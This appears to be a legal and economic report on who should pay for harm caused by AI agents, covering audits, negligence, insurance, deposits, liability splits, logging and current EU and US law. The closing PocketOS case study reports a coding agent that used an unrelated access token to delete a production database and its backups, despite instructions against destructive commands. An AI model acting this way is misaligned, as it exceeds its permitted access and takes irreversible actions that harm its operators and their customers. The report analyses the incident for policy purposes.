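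The last row makes combining audits with easier switching look more important than it is. In this example, audits with a strength of about 0.42 eliminate all harm however hard it is to switch, so at a strength of 1, easier switching adds nothing. Without audits, free switching (s = 0) would still leave expected harm of about 0.21. With an audit strength of 0.2, expected harm would be slightly lower, at 0.19, even for a deployer that was still locked in.

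Raising the visible minimum also helps in this model if it makes harm easier to detect. For the locked-in deployer, raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 would cut expected harm from 0.37 to 0.19. A requirement to let outsiders run their own tests could make harm easier to detect, but a longer form for the developer to fill in probably would not.

Burnat and Davidson offer the example as an illustration and do not estimate it from data. They also say that developers' uneven record on the White House commitments is consistent with their account. That is weak support, because proxy compliance means good visible compliance with little substance, and the low disclosure scores show that visible compliance was poor.

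The link between lock-in and monitoring is also less general than it is in the model, where the deployer monitors only to collect evidence against the developer. A retailer monitors its refund agent mainly to stop bad refunds before the money leaves, and it has reason to do so whether or not it can switch developers. The argument works better for faults that only the developer can fix, such as a closed model's vulnerability to hidden instructions.

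### Audit rights and easier switching in practice

An audit counts as independent in this model only if it finds things the developer could otherwise have hidden. Burnat and Davidson look for auditors who can get access without the developer's permission, have enough staff and money, and can publish bad results. If the developer provides the data, tests and publication terms, the audit adds little and can become a form of proxy compliance. Even a good audit needs a regulator that will act on it, because detection without penalties doesn't change the developer's costs.

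EU law contains both kinds of check. For some high-risk systems, the AI Act lets the provider assess its own compliance. The provider's documents make the system more open to inspection, but the provider still controls what goes into them. The Act also gives the EU's AI Office power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate those models itself, which is much closer to an independent audit. The Digital Services Act sets a precedent in another field by giving approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms. In the model, mandatory incident reports can also help by giving the regulator evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's openness, but only if firms report fully and the regulator follows up.

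A regulator or a large customer could make switching easier by requiring common interfaces and the right to export prompts, logs and fine-tuning data. A deployer could also invite new bids at set intervals. Burnat and Davidson expect easier switching to help most where the deployer bears much of the harm and already knows how to monitor its systems. A deployer that pays for only a fifth of the harm has less reason to collect evidence, even if it can switch easily. Easier switching can also reduce overall welfare if the extra monitoring costs more than the harm it prevents. Independent audits don't have that drawback in the model, but only because the model leaves out the cost of running them.

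Researchers could test these predictions with procurement contracts, which record audit rights, limits on publication and the cost of moving data. The most useful measure would be the gap between the performance a developer reports and what outsiders find when they repeat the tests. If the model is right, that gap should narrow after outsiders gain access, and deployers that switch to more portable systems should monitor more. Following the same deployers before and after their contracts change would give a better answer than a simple comparison between industries, which could mislead because regulators tend to demand audits where the risks are already high.

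## How would paying for harm change what deployers build?

A regulator has to find missing controls before it can fine anyone for them. Under liability, victims sue after they are harmed, so the prospect of paying gives the deployer a reason to prevent harm even if no one inspects its controls. In the $2 million example, controls cut the yearly chance of a $50 million harm from 10% to 2%, so they cover their cost if the deployer has to pay for at least half of the harm.

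### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a deployer pays whenever its agent causes harm, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell short of what a court considers reasonable. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, compares the two with a simple model. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. The best level of care for everyone, x*, minimises

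x + p(x)h

At that level, one more dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of expected harm. Strict liability makes the deployer pay for both care and expected harm, so it minimizes its own total cost by choosing x*. Under negligence, if the court sets the required level of care at x*, a deployer that spends less still pays for both, while one that spends x* pays only for care. The deployer therefore spends x* under this rule too.

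| Deployer's expected cost per year | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Without controls | $5m | $5m |
| With controls | $3m | $2m |
| Gain from building | $2m | $3m |

The deployer builds controls under either rule. The $1m difference in the middle row is the harm that gets past good controls, and under negligence the victims bear it.

That $1m affects how widely the deployer uses its agents. Suppose it could launch in four countries, each of which needs its own $2m controls and leaves $1m of expected harm. Before those costs, the agents would earn $6m, $4m, $2.5m and $1.5m. Under strict liability, the deployer launches only where it earns more than $3m, which means two countries. Under negligence, it pays only the $2m for controls, so it also launches in the third country, where it gains $0.5m and other people lose $1m. Courts seldom correct this because they judge how carefully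 a firm acted, and would struggle to work out how widely it should have operated.

Negligence also misses precautions that a court cannot observe, such as how closely a clerk reads each refund before approving it. Strict liability covers them, since careless approvals cost the deployer money. But under strict liability, victims who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves. A supplier might stop checking strange orders from the retailer's agent. Courts can counter this by denying damages to careless victims. Then, as Shavell shows, the choice between negligence and strict liability depends on whether the deployer's or the victim's level of activity matters more. For a leak of bank details, it is surely the deployer's, because customers can do little about the leak.

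American courts nevertheless use negligence for most accidents. According to Shavell (2018), they impose strict liability only on uncommon activities that are highly dangerous even with reasonable care. Shavell calls the rarity requirement a serious mistake because it exempts every common dangerous activity. AI agents are becoming common, and the refund agent probably isn't dangerous enough to qualify anyway. Strict liability for defective products is a partial exception, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that it has moved towards negligence for faulty designs and warnings. Most deployers therefore need to know what a court would consider reasonable.

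### How a court would judge a missing control

A common test, named after the American judge Learned Hand, treats leaving out a precaution as negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the chance of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. Suppose a stop signal that reaches every helper agent would cost the retailer $100,000 a year, including drills. Each year there is a 4% chance that a hijacked agent keeps running for hours, and stopping it at once would avoid $10m of harm. P × L is $400,000, so going without the signal is negligent. If the signal cost $1m, leaving it out would be reasonable.

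Missing logs are harder to sue over, because a log alone rarely prevents harm. The victim would have to show, for example, that an alarm based on the log would have caught 400 refunds in an hour. The test also applies to each extra layer of logging, so a court could expect the bank in Srikumar and Nguyen's example to keep a basic record of every payment but not to store every reasoning step. Missing logs may even protect a careless deployer if the victim cannot prove what went wrong without them. *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes a way to assign fault for harm done by people and agents together, accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when such evidence is unavailable.

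*Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that a court could get its figures from internal risk assessments, which can contain the probabilities and losses that the test requires. A deployer that wrote down the 4% and the $10m and then did nothing would have a weak defence. This could discourage firms from writing down such estimates, although having no assessment would also look careless.

A deployer cannot defend itself by showing that its competitors lack the same control. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without radios missed a storm warning. Only some tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still found the owners negligent because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. The surveys showing that many organisations have gaps in their controls would therefore be a poor defence. Claimants in data-breach cases already make similar arguments, often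 pointing to missing firewalls, weak encryption or known vulnerabilities that the company ignored, according to Fathom, an AI governance organisation.

Published standards help a court decide a case, but lawyers disagree about how much. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary frameworks, such as the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already carry legal force because courts can use them to decide what is reasonable. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported decisions and found that following a standard almost never settles a case, and that breaking one is rarely enough to lose it. They expect AI standards to carry less weight than older ones because they are based on few accidents. A company's own policies can also count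 against it. If a retailer's manual requires a second approval for refunds over $200 and the retailer skips that step to save time, the victim can use the manual as evidence.

Employing a human approver may not be enough either. An article in the JOLT Digest, published by a Harvard law and technology journal, applies the Hand test to human oversight and concludes that a person's mere presence is insufficient. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Of the errors they made with AI assistance, 45.5% came from trusting the AI too much. Together with the approval experiment at Anthropic, this study makes it harder for a deployer to claim that it could not have known. Reviewing payments after they have gone out is also a weak precaution, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues in discussing the EU's oversight rules.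 It adds that a system can hold one risky action while the agent continues with unrelated work. That lowers B, so a deployer that lets every payment through has less excuse.

A clear statutory duty can replace much of this argument. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety law is itself negligent if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes that deployers file a record stating how long an agent may run before it needs a new assessment, how closely they will monitor it and what will replace it if an alarm sounds. If a regulation required this record, running the agent past its expiry date or leaving it on after an alarm would be negligent without any debate about reasonable care. Hurwitz and Lu point out that the EU's AI Act would not automatically have the same effect, because each member state has its own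 liability law.

Without such duties, deployers may wait years for guidance. Fathom objects that courts set the standard only after people have been hurt, that judges and juries are not experts, and that the technology will have changed by the time of the verdict. Settlements delay guidance further. The parties in a prominent lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used a Character.AI chatbot reportedly settled before any appeal court had ruled. Deployers that cannot tell how much care courts will require may build more safeguards than they need, since a little extra care can spare them all liability, or may avoid useful deployments.

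### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could order. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that such a firm treats any liability greater than its assets as equal to them. If the deployer in the example has only $15m, a $50m judgment would take all of it and bankrupt the firm. Even under full strict liability, controls then save the deployer 8% of $15m, or $1.2m, which is less than the $2m they cost, so it doesn't build them.

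| Deployer's assets | Saving from controls, strict liability | Saving from controls, negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | $0.8m | $1.0m |
| $15m | $1.2m | $1.5m |
| $20m | $1.6m | $2.0m |
| $25m | $2.0m | $2.5m |
| $50m | $4.0m | $5.0m |

A negligence rule works better for firms in the middle of the table. A careful firm escapes liability completely, so controls save it 10% of its assets instead of 8%, and assets of $20m are enough to make the controls worth their cost. This result depends on the court setting the right standard and on the firm being sure that its controls meet it.

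Many deployers are small enough for this to matter. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic case, since many providers are young companies with little money, and their terms of service often limit what a customer can claim. A larger company could similarly limit what it would have to pay by running its agents through a subsidiary with few assets, unless courts held the parent responsible. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence from environmental liability that limited assets weaken incentives in practice.

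The obvious remedy is to require every deployer to have enough assets or insurance to pay. The minimum that makes controls worthwhile under strict liability is

cost of controls ÷ reduction in yearly chance of harm = $2m ÷ 0.08 = $25m

A firm with $15m could buy $10m of insurance. At a fair price, the premium would be $1m a year without controls and $0.2m with them. That $0.8m saving, plus the $1.2m reduction in the firm's own expected losses, is just enough to pay the $2m cost of the controls. The firm's money and insurance together provide $25m of cover, which doesn't fully correct its decision about how widely to deploy, because it still counts only half of the remaining harm. Total cover of $50m would correct both that decision and the decision about whether to install controls.

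All this assumes that the insurer can observe the controls. If it charges the same premium with or without them and pays every claim in full, the firm saves nothing by building them, so compulsory insurance would leave it with less incentive to build them than it had when uninsured. A firm that cannot pay for the harm it might cause has little reason to buy such insurance unless the law requires it.

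Requiring a minimum level of assets avoids the insurer's problem but shuts out some firms that should be operating. Suppose the $15m firm's agents earn $4m a year and, with controls, cost society $3m a year, including the remaining harm. They are worth running, but a $25m asset requirement would ban them, while an insurance requirement would let them continue for a premium of $0.2m. For this reason, Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that the best asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. Allowing insurance does better than requiring assets alone when insurers can observe care; otherwise, either rule may be better. Such requirements also tend to do more harm than good where the only potential victims are customers who understand the risk, since those customers will already pay more for a safer service. This exception doesn't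 cover customers who cannot see a deployer's controls.

### Harms that nobody sues over

A rich deployer may also avoid paying for harm because its victims never sue. Suppose its agent leaks the bank details of a million customers and costs each of them $50, for a total of $50m. Few people will hire a lawyer over $50. If only 30% of the harm leads to successful claims, the deployer pays $15m and has the same incentive as the firm with $15m in assets. Insurance cannot fix this, because the deployer already has the money. Group lawsuits could fix it, or a court could multiply the damages by 3.3 to make up for the missing claims.

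Delay has a milder effect. If the deployer pays the $50m ten years after the failure and discounts future costs at 8% a year, it is worth $23m today. Controls then save about $1.9m, which is slightly too little to justify their cost. In practice, records may also be lost or the company may close during that decade.

The usual model treats harm that never leads to a lawsuit as equivalent to harm that the injurer lacks the assets to pay for. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that the two are not equivalent under more realistic assumptions, and that negligence can then lead to less care than strict liability. The advantage of negligence in the table therefore doesn't always hold.

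### Sharing the bill among frontier developers

Some disasters cause more damage than any company could pay for. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125bn in damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion in costs to the United States from the coronavirus pandemic, and argues that AI could contribute to something worse. The American nuclear industry faced a similar problem, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped its liability at the most insurance it could buy. Kierans and colleagues point out that such a cap limits what the operator pays without limiting the damage.

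Friedman proposes that when one frontier AI company causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of it, the others should cover the rest. The proposal follows the American system of state guaranty associations, in which surviving insurers meet the obligations of a failed one. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Suppose a catastrophe costs $500bn and the company responsible can pay $200bn. Three others with risk weights of 50%, 30% and 20% would owe $150bn, $90bn and $60bn. Any step that cut the chance of this catastrophe by one percentage point would reduce the first company's expected payment by $1.5bn, so it would have good reason to share safety tools with its rivals and press them to accept audits. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to protect such agreements.

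A company might take more risks if its competitors will pay for the consequences. Friedman's main answer is that competitors should pay nothing until the company has spent everything it has, much like a very large insurance deductible. That rule doesn't help if the failed company was about to make an important safety advance, so Friedman also considers having competitors start paying earlier, with their payments treated as loans.

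The risk formula is a bigger weakness. It uses computing power and revenue because they are easy to measure, but a company that builds better controls still pays the same share, since those controls change neither figure. The scheme also depends on ordinary liability law, because the competitors owe nothing until a court holds somebody liable.

This proposal covers frontier developers, including their internal use of their own systems, but not ordinary deployers, and it would not transfer well to most of them. If 10,000 retailers split equally the $35m that the firm with $15m in assets could not pay, each would owe about $3,500 and have no reason to check on the others. A pool of ten hospitals might work, since each of the other nine would owe $3.9m. Developers could also pass their new costs on to deployers, but a fee that is the same for every customer gives none of them a reason to build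 controls. Tsoy describes a case in which making the developer liable only raises its access fees and leaves everyone's investment in safety unchanged.

### Capital posted before deployment

Courts can do nothing after a catastrophe that destroys them, so Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, would collect the money in advance. The paper models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, an AI that could do all human cognitive work. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of deploying, π the chance that the system is safe and D the loss that each rival suffers if it isn't. If the winner takes everything, the expected results for one rival are

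deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

wait while the other deploys: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines and cancels out, so a rival deploys whenever πV exceeds I. With I at $10bn and π at 80%, it deploys for any prize V above $12.5bn, whatever the size of D. If D is $200bn, deployment benefits the two rivals together only when V is above $112.5bn.

Now suppose that whoever deploys first must post a deposit, K, and loses it if the system proves unsafe. Waiting costs nothing extra, so K doesn't cancel out, and the prize has to exceed

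(I + (1 − π)K) / π

A deposit of $400bn, twice D, raises the required prize to the full $112.5bn. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit still helps. In this example, a $100bn deposit would raise the required prize to $37.5bn.

The proposal in the text differs from the equation because a company would lose its deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. The loss would be certain rather than 20% likely, so $80bn would deter an uncertified deployment as well as $400bn does in the equation. But a company with a certificate would not risk its deposit, so the scheme would depend on the quality of the certifier. Tan also concedes that a company expecting to win everything might accept losing its deposit. Tan would therefore combine deposits with an agreement to share the winnings.

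Tan's model covers only the developers in such a race, but a regulator could use smaller deposits for ordinary deployers. As with a fine, the deposit has to be larger when detection is less likely. The firm with $15m in assets gains $0.8m a year by going without controls, so at a 10% detection rate its deposit would have to be $8m. The advantage over a fine is that the firm cannot spend the money before the regulator collects it.

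The deposit also costs careful firms money. If the firm could have earned 6% a year on its $8m elsewhere, and the account pays no interest, the deposit costs it nearly $0.5m a year. The $10m of insurance that brings the same firm up to $25m would cost it $0.2m a year plus the insurer's overheads, provided the insurer can tell that the firm's controls work.

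## Who should be liable, and how can a harm be traced?

In most of the examples so far, the deployer pays for the harm. But a refund agent may use one company's model inside a second company's software on a third company's servers, and any of the three might have been able to prevent a particular failure. Economists usually want liability to fall on the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that when several parties could each reduce the harm, any party exempt from liability will invest too little in doing so.

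The party that could act most cheaply may not know that it needs to. Reed and colleagues observe that companies often keep what they know about risks to themselves for commercial reasons. Some risks arise only when one company's component is combined with another's, so nobody knows about them in advance. Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible, but also hold its suppliers responsible for the risks they help to create.

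### Ways to divide the bill

| Rule | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer pays | Tight permissions, checking, backups | The developer can skimp on safety unseen |
| Developer pays | A more reliable model | The deployer can be careless at the developer's expense |
| Developer pays only if the deployer checked | Checking | Some checks will be for show |
| Both pay in shares | Some of each | Each may count only part of the harm |
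| Responsibility moves upstream as autonomy rises | Safer autonomous agents | The deployer often chooses the autonomy |

Splitting liability into fixed shares can leave both developers and deployers taking too little care. In the $2 million example, a deployer that pays for 40% of the harm still won't build the controls. Splitting liability by fault works better if courts can tell who was careful, because a careless deployer then pays for all of the harm when the developer was careful.

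Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by autonomy and shifts liability from users towards developers and integrators as the level rises. Liability stays largely with the user at levels 1 and 2, starts to move to developers and integrators at levels 3 and 4, and falls more heavily on them at level 5. The approach follows British law on automated vehicles, which protects the person in the car from liability for how the car drives itself.

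Unlike a passenger in a car, a retailer can change what its agent is allowed to do. If it raises the refund limit from $200 to $5,000 and removes the human approver, the agent becomes more autonomous. A simple version of the rule would then move liability to the developer, rewarding the retailer for its own changes. The brief partly avoids this problem by leaving users responsible for how they configure an agent. The rule makes most sense for ready-made agents that buyers can change very little.

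### When should the deployer pay?

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares these rules in a model of an expert who takes advice from an AI system. The expert, whom the paper calls the operator, corresponds to the deployer. For example, an architect can use a proven design or a new one that earns an extra V. With probability q, the new design is unsafe. Using it would then cause other people harm of H, which is more than V, and the architect would lose d in reputation.

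The AI system advises whether the new design is safe. The advice rests on sound information and is correct with probability ρ, the system's reliability. Otherwise it is a hallucination and no better than a coin toss. For a fee of k, the architect can check the advice, which exposes a hallucination with probability m. The developer can spend money to raise ρ above a publicly known baseline, but customers cannot see whether it has done so.

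An architect who follows favourable advice without checking causes harm with probability

q(1 − ρ)/2

because the design has to be unsafe, the system has to hallucinate, and the coin has to land the wrong way. Checking multiplies this by (1 − m). If the architect pays for the harm and would otherwise follow the advice, checking is worthwhile when

m × (1 − ρ)/2 × [q(H + d) − V] ≥ k × (chance of favourable advice)

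The left side is the chance of catching a favourable hallucination multiplied by the expected loss from building on it. The architect then makes the same choice as someone who counted everyone's costs. But the developer doesn't improve the system at all, because customers won't pay extra for reliability they can't see.

If the developer pays instead, it raises ρ until one more unit would cost as much as the harm it would prevent, qH/2. The architect now risks only a damaged reputation and may stop checking. De Chiara and colleagues therefore find that making the operator pay can be better only if it leads the operator to monitor. Otherwise it discourages the developer's investment with no offsetting benefit.

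In their numerical example, converted here into dollars, V and d are each $40,000, H is $200,000, k is $2,000, q is 30% and m is 80%. The combined gain below is what the architect and developer earn together after paying for all harm.

| Baseline reliability | Who pays | Does the architect check? | Final reliability | Chance of harm | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Architect | Yes | 40% | 1.8% | $8,100 |
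| 40% | Developer | No | 55% | 6.7% | $6,000 |
| 80% | Architect | Yes | 80% | 0.6% | $20,400 |
| 80% | Developer | No | 89% | 1.6% | $21,900 |
| 90% | Architect | No | 90% | 1.5% | $23,600 |
| 90% | Developer | No | 98% | 0.3% | $26,000 |

The better liability rule changes as the technology improves. In this example, the architect should pay when baseline reliability is between about 14% and 65%, and the developer should pay above that. At 80%, making the developer pay leads to more accidents than making the architect pay, but it still gives the better overall result because checks cost money and lead the architect to discard some sound designs. Above about 89%, the architect wouldn't check under either rule.

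The developer could be made liable only when the architect has checked. This rule encourages checking, sometimes too much of it. But once the system is reliable enough that nobody checks, the developer escapes liability and stops investing. The rule also fails if a court can verify that a check took place but not what it found. The architect in the example would then pay $2,000 for a check and go ahead even if it exposed a hallucination, because the new design earns $40,000 and the expected loss of reputation is only $12,000.

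The case against making the deployer liable depends on the developer's investment being hidden from customers. If customers could see how reliable a system was, they would pay for reliability, and in the model, deployer liability would then give the best result on both sides. Credible independent testing could therefore be an alternative to moving liability to the developer.

The model covers one developer, assumes that both parties can pay, and rules out contracts that share the cost of an accident. It also concerns advice that a person can inspect before acting, whereas an agent with payment access may act before anyone checks. For such an agent, the most useful precaution is often a permission limit that only the deployer can set. Better AI models make it less important to check every refund, but a $200 refund cap still has little downside and protects against hijacking. The deployer should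 therefore keep some liability even when the AI model is very reliable.

### Blaming the person in the loop

Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes human overseers as a "liability sponge" who take the blame for a badly designed system. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian whom its software had failed to classify correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The driver was careless, but Uber had designed a job that required watching a mostly reliable machine for hours, and people doing that predictably stop paying attention.

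Some overseers cannot check a system's output even when they concentrate. Htin gives the example of a hospital that buys a system because it detects tumours from patterns no human can see, and then asks a doctor to verify the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that the person who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory or retrieval software that caused the error is not.

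Employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence, so a refund clerk would rarely have to cover the retailer's losses. The greater danger is that the investigation stops at the clerk, and nobody asks why the approval screen hid the recipient's account or why one person had to review 400 refunds a day. Htin would treat a deployer as negligent if it made a person oversee an AI system without a workable interface and training in how to handle failures. A workable interface for a court, for example, could make judges record their own reasoning before it shows them a risk score.

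Misplaced blame can also fall on victims. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a faked kidnapping and a loss of data, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again. Where jurors had blamed the AI, they moved some of its share to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on the measure.

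If a jury shifts 10 percentage points of fault to a victim with a $100,000 loss, the victim would lose at least $10,000 of the award in most American states and would receive nothing in a few. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect the full amount they are owed from any firm or user that deployed or used AI without reasonable care. Their participants judged short written scenarios online and did not deliberate, so real juries may divide fault differently.

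### What an investigator needs

| Record | What it can establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent acted, and for whom | Deployer |
| Permissions at the time | Whether the deployer had allowed the action | Deployer, cloud provider |
| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | Whether a change caused the failure | Developer for the model, deployer for the rest |
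| Actions in order | What happened, and where it could have stopped | Deployer, software vendor |
| Checks and approvals | What the reviewer saw and decided | Deployer |

Suppose the refund agent pays $5,000 to a stranger. If the deployer's own settings allowed refunds of that size, the deployer is the obvious defendant. If the deployer set a $200 limit and the vendor's software failed to enforce it, the obvious defendant is the vendor. If the problem began the day after a model update and nothing else had changed, the developer comes under suspicion. Without records of the settings and updates, each company can plausibly blame the others.

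An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for logs. Reed and colleagues point out that a language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible account that need not reflect how it reached its decision. Victims also have to know that an agent was involved, so Interface wants agent IDs and clear signs of agent activity as well as logs.

### Why a firm might prefer to have no records

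Good logs, like written risk assessments, can help victims sue the firm that keeps them. *Operational Agency* would also make a developer's duty to act on a system's warnings grow with the system's ability to predict harm, so a developer that improved the warnings would take on a greater duty to respond to them.

Records can also protect a firm. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* advises deployers to document their controls because jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Whether records help depends on how careful the firm was. Suppose an accident causes $10m of harm, which the firm must pay for in full if it loses in court. Without records, victims can prove fault 30% of the time, so the firm's expected damages are $3m. With good records, victims win 10% of cases against a careful firm and 90% against a careless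 one, so expected damages fall to $1m for the careful firm and rise to $9m for the careless one.

| Expected damages per accident | Victims must prove fault | Court presumes fault if records are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firm with records | $1m | $1m |
| Careless firm with records | $9m | $9m |
| Firm without records | $3m | $9m |

Under the ordinary rule, a firm that stays careless pays less if it keeps no records. Becoming careful and keeping records would save it only $2m per accident. If courts presume that a firm without records was at fault, and victims then win 90% of those cases too, the same change saves $8m. A presumption can therefore encourage firms to take care as well as to keep records. But under the presumption, a firm that stays careless pays $9m with or without records, so making it keep them requires a separate legal duty, backed by a penalty.

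Htin proposes that when an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it could document that it had followed a recognised risk-management process. However, a firm could produce the paperwork without making the system safer. Timestamped records of what the agent did are harder to produce for show than policy documents, and *Delegation Rights* (2026) would hold an agent's provider responsible for failing to keep required logs. Any such presumption should apply to the company that controls the missing record, because a retailer, for example, cannot produce a developer's test results unless its contract gives it access to them.

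### The law in December 2026

The biggest change is the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. Some will be late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported five days before the deadline that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament.

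A company counts as a manufacturer if it sells an agent under its own name or develops a product for its own use. A retailer that only rents an agent generally does not. The makers of a defective component and of the finished product can both be liable, in which case the victim can claim the full amount from either. Manufacturers are also liable for faulty updates and missing safety updates while they control the software.

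The directive makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a firm that never recorded anything may have nothing to disclose. A second presumption can help the claimant in that case. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption.

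The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of private data. It doesn't cover money stolen after the retailer's agent leaks customers' bank details, so those customers would have to rely on data protection or national law.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have filled part of this gap. According to De Chiara and colleagues, it included a presumption of fault for AI operators across a broad range of damage. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. Supporters of new rules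 also want them to cover harm that agents cause during testing, before the agents are on the market.

Under section 1714.46 of California's civil code, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that others were at fault (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). A retailer can therefore argue that the developer was at fault, but not that the AI agent acted on its own. Colorado's new law divides fault proportionally between developers and deployers, but only in discrimination cases about the decisions it covers.

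Courts have been unsympathetic to companies that try to avoid responsibility for their own AI systems. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. Suppliers may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed against a company whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. This early ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

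These cases concern bad answers and decisions, but American law is less settled for agents that break into other companies' systems. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt existing law covers such agents. In October, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

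### Contracts that move the loss

Companies can agree to shift some liability costs among themselves. If a court makes the retailer pay and the developer has promised to reimburse it, the developer bears the cost, and the retailer has less reason to check. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its AI software. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the developer to investing more in avoiding infringement. A promise that applied only to customers who used specified controls would also encourage customers to use them.

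By contrast, JPMorgan's contract leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The EU directive forbids terms that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, but it doesn't cover lost money, so it wouldn't help a client whose agent made a bad payment. Interface notes that deployers often bear too much of the legal burden because they have little power to negotiate. For example, a small retailer that accepts a developer's standard terms may have to pay for failures that only the developer could have prevented.

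The victim usually has no contract with the developer. If the deployer has gone bankrupt, the developer's promise to reimburse it is worth little to the victim unless the victim can claim directly from the developer.

### Applying the rules to the PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. In April 2026, PocketOS was using a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, it found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and one call to Railway's interface.

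The volume held the live database and its backups. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours and disrupted the rental firms. Railway later recovered the data.

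| Company | What it might have done | What it was placed to know |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the deployer | Kept the token out of reach, stored a backup elsewhere | Its own files and backups |
| Cursor, the agent's supplier | Held destructive commands for approval | Which commands its agents can run |
| Anthropic, the developer | Trained the model to follow prohibitions more reliably | How often the model breaks them in tests |
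| Railway, the cloud provider | Delayed deletions, issued narrower tokens | What each token allows |

If the deployer pays, PocketOS compensates the rental firms. This gives it good reason to keep separate backups, which would have limited the damage whatever the agent did. But PocketOS could not retrain the model and, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, it hadn't realised that the token allowed deletion. If Anthropic pays, it has more reason to improve the model, but it had no way of knowing where PocketOS kept its tokens. The upstream rule would probably make Cursor and Anthropic pay much of the compensation, since the agent chose the deletion by itself, although PocketOS had left it a token that could delete live data.

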